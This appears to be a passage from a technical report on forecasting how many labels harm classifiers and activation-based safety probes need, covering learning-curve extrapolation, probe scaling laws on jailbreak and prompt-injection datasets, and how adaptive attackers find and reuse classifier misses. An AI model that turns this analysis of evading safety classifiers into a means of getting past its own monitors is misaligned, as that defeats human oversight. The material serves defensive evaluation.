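The builder can estimate the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap. Each round resamples the harmful test inputs, keeping related ones together, and uses the same resample for every classifier. It also resamples the harmless inputs, resets the thresholds, and picks at random from the training draws at each size. The builder then refits the curve and solves for the number of positives needed. Several hundred rounds give a range for that number, and the share of rounds in which the curve's floor was above the target, so no number of positives was enough. Leaving out those rounds would make the forecast look much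 better than it is.

The bootstrap assumes the formula is correct, so the builder should repeat it for each plausible formula. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, argue that forecasters have focused too much on finding the single best curve and too little on uncertainty. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of possible accuracies at each larger dataset size. They judge it partly by how often that range contains the true accuracy.

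The last step, solving the fitted formula for the number of positives, magnifies small errors. On the true curve, reaching 3% takes 40,000 positives. If the builder's estimate of the floor is 0.3 percentage points too low and everything else is right, the formula gives 24,000. If the estimate is 0.3 points too high, it gives 82,000.

### How accurate past extrapolations were

Chang and colleagues trained a language classifier on 1% to 10% of the data for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They fitted three formulas to its accuracy and combined them to predict its accuracy when trained on 55% to 100% of the data. The predictions were off by about 0.9 percentage points on average. They also used the curves to estimate the point where more data would add little. The accuracy predicted at that point differed from the actual accuracy with all the data by 2.4 to 5.6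 points. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work as well on more complex tasks, and they tested only random sampling. For a builder forecasting an FNR of 3%, an error of 0.9 points would be almost a third of the FNR.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested whether such forecasts lead to good decisions about how much data to collect. Their four formulas included a power law with an adjustable offset, which works like a floor, and an arctangent curve. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs, they needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. When they fitted the formulas to 600,000 images, the predicted accuracy at 900,000 was off by only 1 to 6 points, but the estimated number of images needed for 67% was off by 120,000 to 310,000.

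A curve that predicted accuracy better didn't always give a better estimate of how much data was needed. When fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent predicted accuracy at larger sizes to within about 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But it estimated that reaching 67% accuracy would take about 4.5 million images, five times the number actually needed. The power law usually underestimated the number, and researchers who relied on it and collected data only once could end up with as little as 43% of the images they needed.

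They found two ways to reduce this risk. The first was to collect data in up to five rounds and refit the curve after each, which raised the power law's worst result on ImageNet from 43% to 85% of the data needed. The second was to aim above the target by a margin learned from a previous dataset. With both methods, the three formulas that usually underestimated the requirement led them to collect between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum. With only one round, the margin could lead them to collect far too much data. On one image-segmentation task, it changed the power law's result from 58% of the data needed to about 25 times the amount needed.

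In the rare-harm example, a builder using the pure power law could aim for 2.3% instead of 3%. The formula would then give about 43,000 positives, which is enough to reach 3% on the true curve. No margin would help with a target of 1%, because that is below the true curve's floor. Lucas and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on curves they had already measured, and they assumed that the model and the data source stayed the same.

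When data can be collected only once, they suggest using the lowest and highest estimates from several formulas as bounds. For image classification, the amount of data needed fell within these bounds more than 80% of the time. But the bounds can be very wide. For one object-detection task, the lower bound averaged 0.56 times the data needed and the upper bound averaged 31 times.

The choice of training runs matters too, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They studied language models, whose error during training depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of text D:

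error = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E.

Researchers often increase the number of parameters N and the amount of text D together, so that D = kN with k fixed. If α and β are nearly equal, the formula reduces to roughly (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α) + E. The runs determine the sum in brackets but provide very little information about A and B separately, so the fit can be very inaccurate for any other ratio of text to parameters.

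To test this, they trained models with 5 to 77 million parameters in two layouts. One used 12 fixed ratios of text to parameters, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of text. Curves fitted to the fixed-ratio layout explained more of the variation in their own training runs than curves fitted to the grid did (98.5% compared with 95.3%), but less of the variation in held-out runs (83.7% compared with 93.2%). The grid gave better predictions in 97.3% of comparisons, although these were not independent because they reused the same training runs. The advantage was much less clear in public results from other groups, some of which used larger models. At one setting, layouts with freely varying ratios predicted better in only about half the comparisons on those results.

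The same algebra applies to a builder who switches to a larger model whenever the training set grows. The fitted curve may describe past results well, but it can't show what more labels would achieve with the model unchanged. Similarly, if every training set has five negatives per positive, the curve can't show the effect of adding positives alone. To measure that effect, the builder has to vary the numbers of positives and negatives separately.

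### Signs of a bad fit

A close fit is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. The study of medical events found that a power law fitted its curves almost perfectly within the measured range, but concluded that extrapolation needed further research. Yan and colleagues excluded flat curves when comparing formulas because nearly any formula does well on them.

The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size. If the measured points are below a fitted power law in the middle and above it at both ends, the curve is probably levelling off. The builder can check this by calculating the exponent between each pair of neighbouring sizes:

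b = ln(FNR₁/FNR₂) / ln(n₂/n₁).

In the example, the exponent is 0.39 between 400 and 1,600 positives and 0.32 between 1,600 and 6,400. It would be 0.23 and 0.15 over the next two fourfold increases. A steady fall like this suggests a floor, while a rise suggests an exponential or a broken power law. A single drop may be due to chance.

A fitted floor below zero, or exactly at a limit set by the fitting program, usually means the data can't determine the floor. The same may be true if the forecast changes a lot when the builder drops the smallest size or adds one more training draw. If the points scatter far more than the binomial formula and the training draws can explain, the cause may be inconsistent tuning or a drifting threshold. An FNR that clearly rises with more data rules out all five formulas in the table over that range.

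Forecasts also become less reliable with distance. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (Laber, Shedden and Yang, 2012) found in simulations that learning curves could be estimated with useful accuracy up to about four times the available data. The power law's figure of 450,000 positives is 70 times the largest training set in the example. Forecasting to four times that set would reach only 25,600 positives, where the true curve and the power law differ by just half a percentage point.

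## How safety probes improve with more labels

Wu and Wei trained safety probes on 32 to a million labels. They define error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 0 for a perfect ranking. Over that range of labels, the error starts near 0.5, falls and levels off, so their results are a good test of whether a builder can forecast the number of labels a probe needs. They found that the Hill curve was the best of four one-constant formulas. They also varied the language model whose activations the probe reads, to predict a probe's error on a new model before training the probe.

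### Six sets of matched pairs

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets, many of which were too easy or too small. On 14 of them they could also test a classifier based only on which words appeared, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe trained on 32 labels already reached an AUROC of 0.90 on seven of the 14, which left little room for more labels to improve it.

They therefore built six datasets from matched pairs. The two examples in each pair have opposite labels and differ only in the words that determine the label. In *Truth*, one statement gives a correct fact, such as which armed service a person belonged to, and the other substitutes a wrong answer. In *Sycophancy*, a user makes one of these true or false claims and the assistant agrees. *Policy violation* shows the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't.

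The other three datasets concern harmful requests. For *General harm*, Claude rephrased requests from public red-teaming collections as a real person might type them, then wrote a closely matched harmless version of each. The typical pair differs in seven words. *Jailbreak* puts these pairs inside text meant to make a model comply, and *Prompt injection* puts them inside emails, web pages and other data that an AI agent might read.

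Matching removes most, but not all, of the easy clues. While Claude was writing the *General harm* pairs, a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. After a further round of corrections, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs. A probe may also learn something about how Claude writes harmful requests, which would not help it with requests from people.

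Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to act as assistants. Most of the evidence comes from seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

They compared two probe designs. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. The last-token probe is a logistic regression that reads one layer at the last token. The CC++ probe, which follows the design of Cunningham and colleagues, reads every layer at every token. It smooths the token scores and takes the highest as the input's score. On the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

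### The two laws

The first law gives the lowest error a probe reaches on a model with N billion parameters:

E(N) = A·N^(−α).

For the CC++ probe on *Truth* with Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. After a million labels, the measured error was 0.18 on the smallest model and 0.056 on the largest. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as the lowest error a model of that size can reach, because by then more labels barely reduce the error.

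The second law describes how the error approaches this floor as the number of labels D grows:

E(N,D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N).

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The fraction falls to one half when D reaches B/√N, and continues towards zero as D grows. This is the Hill curve with a floor, where the starting error is 0.5 and the steepness g is 1. For *Truth* on Qwen2.5, B is 3,400, so the error falls halfway from 0.5 to its floor with 3,400 labels for a model with 1 billion parameters, and with 1,700 labels for one with 4 billion.

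The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters. Its floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22), or about 0.096. With 10,000 labels, D√N is about 27,600, and the fraction is 3,400/31,000, or 0.11. The error is then

0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 ≈ 0.14.

The measured error at 10,000 labels was higher, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.20. The next table compares the number of labels, D, predicted by the law with the number this model needed in practice.

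| Target error | Labels needed according to the law | Labels needed when measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3,600 | 6,200 |
| 0.15 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.10 | 120,000 | More than 1 million |

The law predicted about half the labels that the probe needed to reach an error of 0.15. No number of labels in the experiment was enough to reach 0.10, because that target is so close to the lowest error the law predicts that a small mistake in the prediction determines whether the probe can reach it at all.

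The 7B model did badly for its size, whereas the 3B model reached 0.15 with only 8,500 labels. The second law can't describe such exceptions because it uses one value of B for all seven models. Its root-mean-square error was 0.030, and fitting a separate halfway point for each model reduced that to 0.017. The square root is also something of a compromise. It matches the trend across the Qwen2.5 models, but when Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary, the best value for the CC++ probe on *Truth* ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families.

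The constants differ so much between model families and tasks that a builder can't reuse constants from one family or task for another. On *Truth*, an 8B Qwen3.5 model needs about 140 labels to get halfway to its floor, while an 8B Qwen2.5 model needs about 1,200. The table below shows the differences between tasks for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5.

| Task | Floor after doubling the model's size | Labels for an error of 0.10, 7B model | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72B model |
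|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | × 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | × 0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | × 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | × 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Truth | × 0.86 | Not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | × 0.87 | Not reached | 20,000 |

*Jailbreak* uses mostly the same requests as *General harm*. On the 72B model, hiding them inside attack text raised the number of labels needed from 120 to 20,000. A learning curve measured on plainly worded requests would greatly underestimate how many labels are needed for disguised ones.

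### Why the last-token probe needs another constant

On a logarithmic scale, changing B moves the curve left or right but leaves its shape alone. Whatever B is, the second law says that the error goes from 10% to 90% of the way to its floor as the labels increase 81-fold. The last-token probe improves more gradually than that. Wu and Wei therefore added the steepness g:

E(N,D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g).

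For the last-token probe on *Truth* with Qwen2.5, the best fit is g = 0.61 and B ≈ 300. With this g, getting 90% of the way takes more than 1,300 times as many labels as getting 10% of the way.

With these constants, the last-token probe on the 7B model needs about 110 labels to get halfway to its floor, and the CC++ probe needs about 1,230. To get 90% of the way, the last-token probe needs about 4,000 labels and the CC++ probe about 11,000. But to get 99% of the way, the last-token probe needs about 200,000 and the CC++ probe about 120,000. The CC++ probe also has the lower floor.

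A builder with few labels should therefore start with the simpler probe. On the 32B model, the laws predicted from smaller models that the CC++ probe would overtake the simpler one at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a fixed rule of switching at 10,000 labels.

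The steepness depends on the task as well as the probe. For the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5, the best g was 0.42 on *General harm* and 0.37 on *Prompt injection*. Wu and Wei fix g at 1 for this probe so that the law has one fewer constant to fit, which reduces accuracy only slightly in most cases. But fitting g would have cut the law's typical error from 0.040 to 0.012 on *General harm* and from 0.045 to 0.015 on *Prompt injection*. Anyone forecasting label needs for harmful requests would do better to fit g for both designs.

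### How well the laws predict

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. With the most labels available, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest models in the fit were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

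These percentages are a test of only the first law, which concerns model size. When Wu and Wei predicted the next model's whole learning curve, from 32 labels up, 47% of the predictions were within 0.02. They also fitted the laws to Qwen2.5 results with up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million labels, which is closer to what a builder needs to know when deciding whether to buy more. Of these predictions, 52% were within 0.02 for the CC++ probe and 76% for the last-token probe.

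A margin of 0.02 is wide when the error is small, and the measured error was 0.1 or less in 53 of the 72 predictions for the next model. The median prediction was off by 19% of the true error, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would do no better than the last.

Wu and Wei also tested whether adding labels or moving to a larger model would reach a target error with less compute. They measured compute as the number of parameters times the number of labels, which is roughly the amount needed to run the training examples through the model. They kept 45 cases in which both options reached the target and one needed at least twice as much compute as the other. The table shows how often each rule picked the option that needed less compute.

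| Rule | Correct choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Wu and Wei's two laws | 33 (73%) |
| Switch to the larger model once the current curve has flattened | 26 (58%) |
| Joint formula | 20 (44%) |
| Add labels if the current model's fitted curve reaches the target | 18 (40%) |
| Additive formula | 17 (38%) |

The joint and additive formulas come from research on training language models. The additive one is the formula that Kricheli and colleagues studied, with labels in place of text. In this formula, an extra thousand labels reduce the error by the same amount on a small model as on a large one, so it can't represent the finding that larger models need fewer labels. The joint formula,

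error = E∞ + [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D),

where E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels and an unlimited model, does let the two interact. But neither formula starts from an error of 0.5 at zero labels, and both give impossibly high errors when labels are very few.

The low score of the rule based on the current model's own curve is only limited evidence against ordinary learning-curve forecasts. The rule fits a power law with a floor and adds labels whenever the fitted curve reaches the target. It doesn't compare costs, so it can correctly forecast how many labels are needed and still choose the more expensive option. The 45 cases also share models and tasks, so the laws' lead of seven over the flattening rule is modest evidence in their favor.

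An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right choice of model. Wu and Wei used results with up to 10,000 labels to decide how to reach an error of 0.13 on *Truth*. The laws predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230, which would make the 14B model slightly cheaper. The 14B model was cheaper, but the 7B model's error was still above 0.15 with 14,900 labels.

If labels are the main expense, as they usually are for rare harms, needing half as many would give the 14B model a much bigger advantage. But the builder may not be able to choose the model, because a probe normally reads the activations of the model already handling the conversation.

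That model has usually had further training as an assistant, which changes the learning curve. Wu and Wei checked this with last-token probes on the assistant versions of the seven Qwen2.5 models. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Probes on assistant models should therefore need fewer labels than these laws predict, but an accurate forecast requires fitting the curve to the assistant model itself.

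### From AUROC to missed harm

To turn these errors into missed harm, a builder needs to know the FNR at a chosen FPR. AUROC alone doesn't determine it, so the conversion requires an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that harmful and harmless scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and FNR = Φ(z − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold is z standard deviations above the centre of the harmless scores, and z is 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%. An AUROC of 0.99 gives a d of 3.29, so the FNR is Φ(−0.20), or 42%.

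| AUROC | Error (1 − AUROC) | Harm missed at an FPR of 1% | Harm missed at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.14 | 79% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2% | 10% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the probe in the worked example above, with 10,000 labels and an error of 0.14, would therefore miss 94% of its targets. The 72B model's best error on *Truth*, 0.056, corresponds to missing 80%. A probe would need an error of about 0.0004 to miss only 5%. The lowest error floor under the first law for any of the six tasks on Qwen2.5 is about 0.009, for *General harm* on the 72B model, which corresponds to missing about 40%.

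A prediction within 0.02 of the true error may still leave a wide range of possible FNRs. If the predicted error is 0.05, the true error could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, which converts to an FNR between 67% and 84% at an FPR of 0.1%.

Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, and the share of harmful inputs missed depends heavily on that assumption. If the harmful scores were twice as spread out as the harmless ones, an AUROC of 0.99 would mean missing 15% of harmful inputs instead of 42%. If they were half as spread out, it would mean missing 84%. The table helps judge whether a published AUROC is close to good enough, but a builder still has to measure the FNR directly.

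In an appendix, Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the miss rate at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. For the CC++ probe on four of the tasks, the fitted curves typically deviated from the measured miss rates by 2 to 6 percentage points at an FPR of 1%, and by 1 to 3 points at 0.1%. They conclude that the laws fit miss rates about as well as they fit 1 − AUROC, but they don't report the miss rates. If most of the probes miss more than 80% of harmful inputs at an FPR of 0.1%, as the bell-curve conversion suggests, then most of the measurements at that FPR lie between 80% and 100%, and a curve can fit them closely but still be wrong about where the miss rate would reach 5%.

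The label counts also need converting when positives are rare, because half the examples in each dataset have the harmful or otherwise unwanted label. So 10,000 labels include about 5,000 positives. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a builder would have to label about 50 million randomly chosen inputs to find that many.

The harmless examples are also unlike ordinary traffic, because nearly all of them closely resemble a harmful one. This probably makes ranking harder, so a probe might need fewer labels to reach the same AUROC on real conversations. Its FNR at a strict threshold could still be high there, because some of the highest-scoring harmless inputs in real traffic may be unlike any in the matched pairs.

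### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Wu and Wei built their test examples the same way as their training examples. *Truth* and *Sycophancy* are the more demanding tests because they hold out whole types of fact, such as who someone married. *Jailbreak* holds out only the pairs of requests. The same 257 templates and four text encodings appear in both training and testing, so the results measure how well a probe detects new requests in templates and encodings it has already seen. *Prompt injection* has the same limitation.

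Few other studies vary the number of labels. Wu and Wei compare their study with five earlier probe studies. Only one of these, by Cunningham and colleagues, tested a series of label counts, and none checked a fitted law by extrapolation. Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments cover a few small label counts, with at most 150 positives.

Benchmarks more often compare finished classifiers of different sizes. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In every family that offered several sizes of the same release, the larger version did better, but the gain varied widely. On user prompts, going from 0.5B to 8B parameters raised PolyGuard's F1 from 83.5% to 91.2%. Going from 0.6B to 8B raised YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on prompts by only 0.03 percentage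 points, although its score on the reasoning that models write before answering rose from 76.6% to 84.3%.

Comparisons between releases are harder to interpret. LlamaGuard-4, with 12B parameters, scored 66.5% on prompts, while the 8B version of LlamaGuard-3 scored 73.1%. The releases use different underlying models, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of size. None of its comparisons shows how more labels would affect a given classifier.

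Error rates on the benchmark are also far too high for detecting rare harm. PolyGuard-8B, the best model on prompts, had an FNR of 9.6% at an FPR of 9.1%. On the 10 million inputs of the running example, it would produce about 911,000 false alarms and 904 correct flags. Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering its FPR to 0.1% would raise its FNR to about 67%. Its performance also depended on the kind of attack. When requests were hidden in encoded text, its F1 on the models' reasoning fell from 82.6% to 15.3%.

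*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the data instead of the amount. Its probe reads a model's activations just after the model generates the first token of an answer and predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful. The probe was trained and tested on five safety datasets, using answers from two 8B models. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the probe's F1 averaged 73% on Llama-3.1 and 77% on Qwen3. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, the averages fell to 52% and 63%.

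These scores appear to average the F1 for harmful answers with the F1 for harmless ones, so a program that flagged nothing could score close to 50% when nearly all the answers were harmless. Some of the test sets were very small. For Qwen3 on one dataset, the published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. The drop on unfamiliar data is more convincing than any single score because it occurred in nine of the ten combinations of model and training dataset. The exception was Qwen3 trained on the S-Eval dataset, where the score stayed at 72%. The unfamiliar data came from different sources, but nobody had written it to get past this probe.

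## How adaptive adversaries break the independent-sampling assumption

An adaptive adversary chooses inputs in response to what a classifier catches and misses. A learning curve forecasts the miss rate on the assumption that inputs are drawn independently from the training distribution. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways an attacker can violate this assumption. The attacker can send unusual inputs, which changes the distribution. In the unseen-types model, for example, an attacker who picks a type the classifier has never seen always gets through, however low the miss rate is. The attacker can also find one input that the classifier misses and keep sending it, which makes the inputs depend on each other. A classifier that handles unusual inputs well may still have no protection against a repeated one.

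A builder's usual checks can't reveal either problem, because they only resample data from before deployment. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore recommend writing down what the attacker wants, knows about the classifier, and can change in an input, and then simulating attacks before deployment.

### Searching for a miss

Suppose an attacker makes k attempts, and the classifier misses each one with probability q, independently of the others. It catches all of them with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one miss is

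1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance. On average, the first miss comes after 1/q attempts.

| FNR per attempt | Average attempts to the first miss | Attempts for a 95% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

By the rule of three, the last column is about 3/q, which is also the number of harmful test inputs a builder needs to show that the FNR is below q. For q = 0.001, the attacker can write the 3,000 harmful inputs, but the builder has to label 30 million random inputs to find that many at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

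More labels lengthen the attacker's search, but only slowly. If the FNR falls as n^(−b), the average number of attempts rises as n^b. Collecting 100 times as many labels therefore multiplies the average by 10 if b = 0.5, but only by about 3 if b = 0.25. A floor on the FNR also limits the average. On the earlier example curve with a floor of 2%, the average is 22 attempts at 6,400 training positives and 38 at 102,400, and it cannot rise above 50 however many labels are collected.

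The builder has one advantage, because the same labels make the search longer for every attacker. A thousand attackers working alone have to carry out a thousand searches, but one search is enough if they share what they find.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help either the attacker or the defender. Most classifiers give the same output for the same input, so the attacker has to change something between attempts. If the changes are superficial, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 0.1% of attackers have a request that always gets through and the rest have one that never does, so 1,000 attempts are no better than one. But attackers who learn from their failures may need far fewer than 1/q attempts. The formula can't show which effect is larger, so builders use red-teaming to find out.

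### Reusing a miss

Once an attacker has found a miss, the FNR no longer describes what happens next. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers an attacker who sends ordinary test inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, then repeats that input for as long as the classifier stays the same. If the attacker sends m requests in total, he puts the share that succeed at

(m − 1/q) / m.

With m = 10,000 and q = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 requests to find an input the classifier misses, then repeats it for the other 9,000. This gives a success rate of 90%, compared with 0.1% under independent sampling. In Goodfellow's example, an image classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 attempts, so an attacker with 10,000 attempts succeeds on 99.5% of them.

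This formula uses the average length for every search. That is too optimistic for the builder when m is small, because some attackers succeed early by chance. The next table averages over all possible searches, again with q = 0.1%.

| Requests sent | Share that get through, all different | Share that get through, first miss reused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
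| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

The correction lowers the error rate a builder needs to target. Goodfellow's formula implies that an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 would limit an attacker with 10,000 requests to a 5% success rate. The exact average success rate at that error rate is 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. If the builder starts from an FNR of 0.1% and the exponent is 0.5, reaching that lower error rate takes 10,000 times as many labels.

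One attacker can also largely determine the overall FNR. In the running example, the classifier misses 50 of 1,000 harmful inputs. Suppose one more person sends 10,000 harmful requests. The classifier catches the first 20 but misses the next, and the attacker repeats that one for the rest. The classifier then misses about 10,030 of 11,000 harmful inputs, or 91%. How well this figure reflects the damage depends on the type of harm. If the requests are for scam emails to different people, every repetition can do new damage. If they all ask the same question about weapons, the first answer does nearly all the damage, and the builder should count how many people got an answer instead of how many inputs got through.

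A classifier could resist repeated attacks by refusing any input it has already seen. Goodfellow uses this idea to show that a classifier that keeps changing can resist repetition better than any fixed one, but he doesn't offer it as a practical defense. An attacker could evade it by adding small variations, and it would also refuse the many harmless people who send identical inputs. Randomizing verdicts helps only partly, because an attacker who finds an input that the classifier misses more than half the time can keep sending it and get through at that rate.

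### When the classifier changes what people send

Traffic can change even if nobody searches systematically for misses. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give the example of a network monitor that blocks or slows suspicious traffic. An attacker who was sending a few large bursts notices the response and spreads the traffic out. Woodruff and Zhou stress that such feedback doesn't have to be malicious, since ordinary users also adjust to what a system shows them.

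Research on strategic classification models this response as a trade-off between costs and benefits. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) sets out the standard version, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person with input x changes it to the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is +1 if the classifier accepts the input and −1 if it rejects it, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people whose inputs would fail change them only if a successful change costs less than 2.

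In the earlier bell-curve example, the classifier has an FNR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Suppose everyone can reword their input to lower its score by up to one standard deviation. Harmful inputs just above the threshold can now get below it, and the FNR rises to 26%. The builder can bring it back to 5% by lowering the threshold by one standard deviation, but 1.8% of harmless inputs would then score too high before any rewording. That is about 183,000 inputs in the running example, up from 10,000. About 173,000 of them could get through if their senders reworded them, and the other 10,000 would remain false alarms, as before.

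*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) discusses the same burden on people who have to edit inoffensive posts that a platform wrongly censored. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this burden as the average cost that deserving people must incur to get a good outcome. It also cautions that real people are unlikely to find the exact best response, so the 26% above is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

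More labels don't always solve the problem. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a family of classifiers can be learnable from ordinary data but unlearnable when people change their inputs strategically, even if the cost function for those changes is very simple.

Performative prediction is the broader study of predictions that influence what they predict. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which can make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes such self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A forecast of how much harm a classifier will miss can be self-negating, because scammers abandon the scams it catches and put more effort into those it misses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks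 on classifiers as one kind of performative prediction.

Builders commonly respond by retraining on newer data. Researchers look for an equilibrium, a classifier that works best on the traffic its own use produces. Such a classifier may not exist. Suppose scammers have two scripts, and the builder can catch only one without exceeding the limit on false alarms. The scammers will use whichever script the classifier doesn't catch, so a classifier trained on last month's scams will always be out of date.

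Feedback also makes a learning curve harder to interpret. A classifier trained on 1,000 positives would catch different inputs from one trained on 10,000, so adversaries would respond to them differently. The builder compares both on one test set, which may not resemble the traffic either would face after deployment.

### Attackers who can alter each input slightly

Learning theory offers guarantees against some attackers, but the guarantees get weaker as attackers gain freedom. A heavily restricted attacker can alter each input within a fixed limit but can't choose the original inputs. Against this attacker, a classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted alteration causes a mistake.

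Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many more examples this takes in a simple model. Each input has d features, and the two classes form two round clouds. Every feature is a weak clue to the class, but together they are strong evidence. The researchers set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, reaching a robust error of 1% can take a number of examples of the order of

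ε²√d.

The classifier needs the extra examples because training on one example gives it very noisy weights. An attacker can use those weights to choose which way to shift each feature slightly, and across thousands of features the shifts add up to a wrong answer. More examples average out the noise. For a fixed ε, going from 10,000 features to 1 million multiplies the number of examples needed by ten. With far fewer examples than this, no training method can do much better than guessing, even if the attacker knows nothing about the particular classifier.

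Schmidt and colleagues also found that data with features that are either on or off can be easier to protect. One example was again enough for a low ordinary error, and a classifier that rounded each altered feature back to on or off needed no more examples to resist small shifts. Classifiers that only added up weighted features still needed many more.

They also compared learning curves in experiments with images. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. A builder who stopped labelling when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have missed some of the protection that more data could provide. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained to resist attacks fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on new images it was about 87% accurate without an attack and 47%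 accurate with one.

Later work complicates the conclusion that robustness simply needs more labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts, which measure accuracy and whether the classification stays the same when the input changes slightly. Only the accuracy part needs labels, so much of the training for robustness can use unlabelled data. This may help less with rare harm, because nearly all unlabelled traffic is harmless and would mostly teach the classifier to be stable on harmless inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models, extra data can widen the gap in error between robust and ordinary classifiers, at least at first.

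Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that if a family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, some training method can achieve a robust error close to the best in the family, whatever alterations the attacker can make. But the number of examples needed can be exponential in the VC dimension, whereas ordinary learning needs a number proportional to it. The method may also have to produce a classifier outside the family, such as a vote among several members. For some families with a VC dimension of only 1, any method that must pick a member of the family can fail, however many examples it has.

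This guarantee depends on clean, independent training examples and on a definition of the permitted alterations. For images, the builder can define them by limiting how much each pixel changes. It is much harder to define all the rewordings that preserve a harmful request's meaning.

### Attackers who adapt but cannot aim precisely

When attackers adapt over time, no single distribution defines the error rate, so theorists count mistakes over T rounds instead. In each round, the attacker chooses an input, and the learner classifies it and then receives the correct label. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier in its family.

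Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied attackers who can react to everything that has happened so far but can't choose an exact input. The attacker picks a distribution, and chance draws an input from it. The distribution is σ-smooth if it makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform draw would. With σ = 0.001, for example, a set that makes up one millionth of all possible inputs can receive at most one thousandth of the attacks. The regret is then of the order of

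√(T·d·log(1/σ)),

where d is the VC dimension, leaving out some smaller factors.

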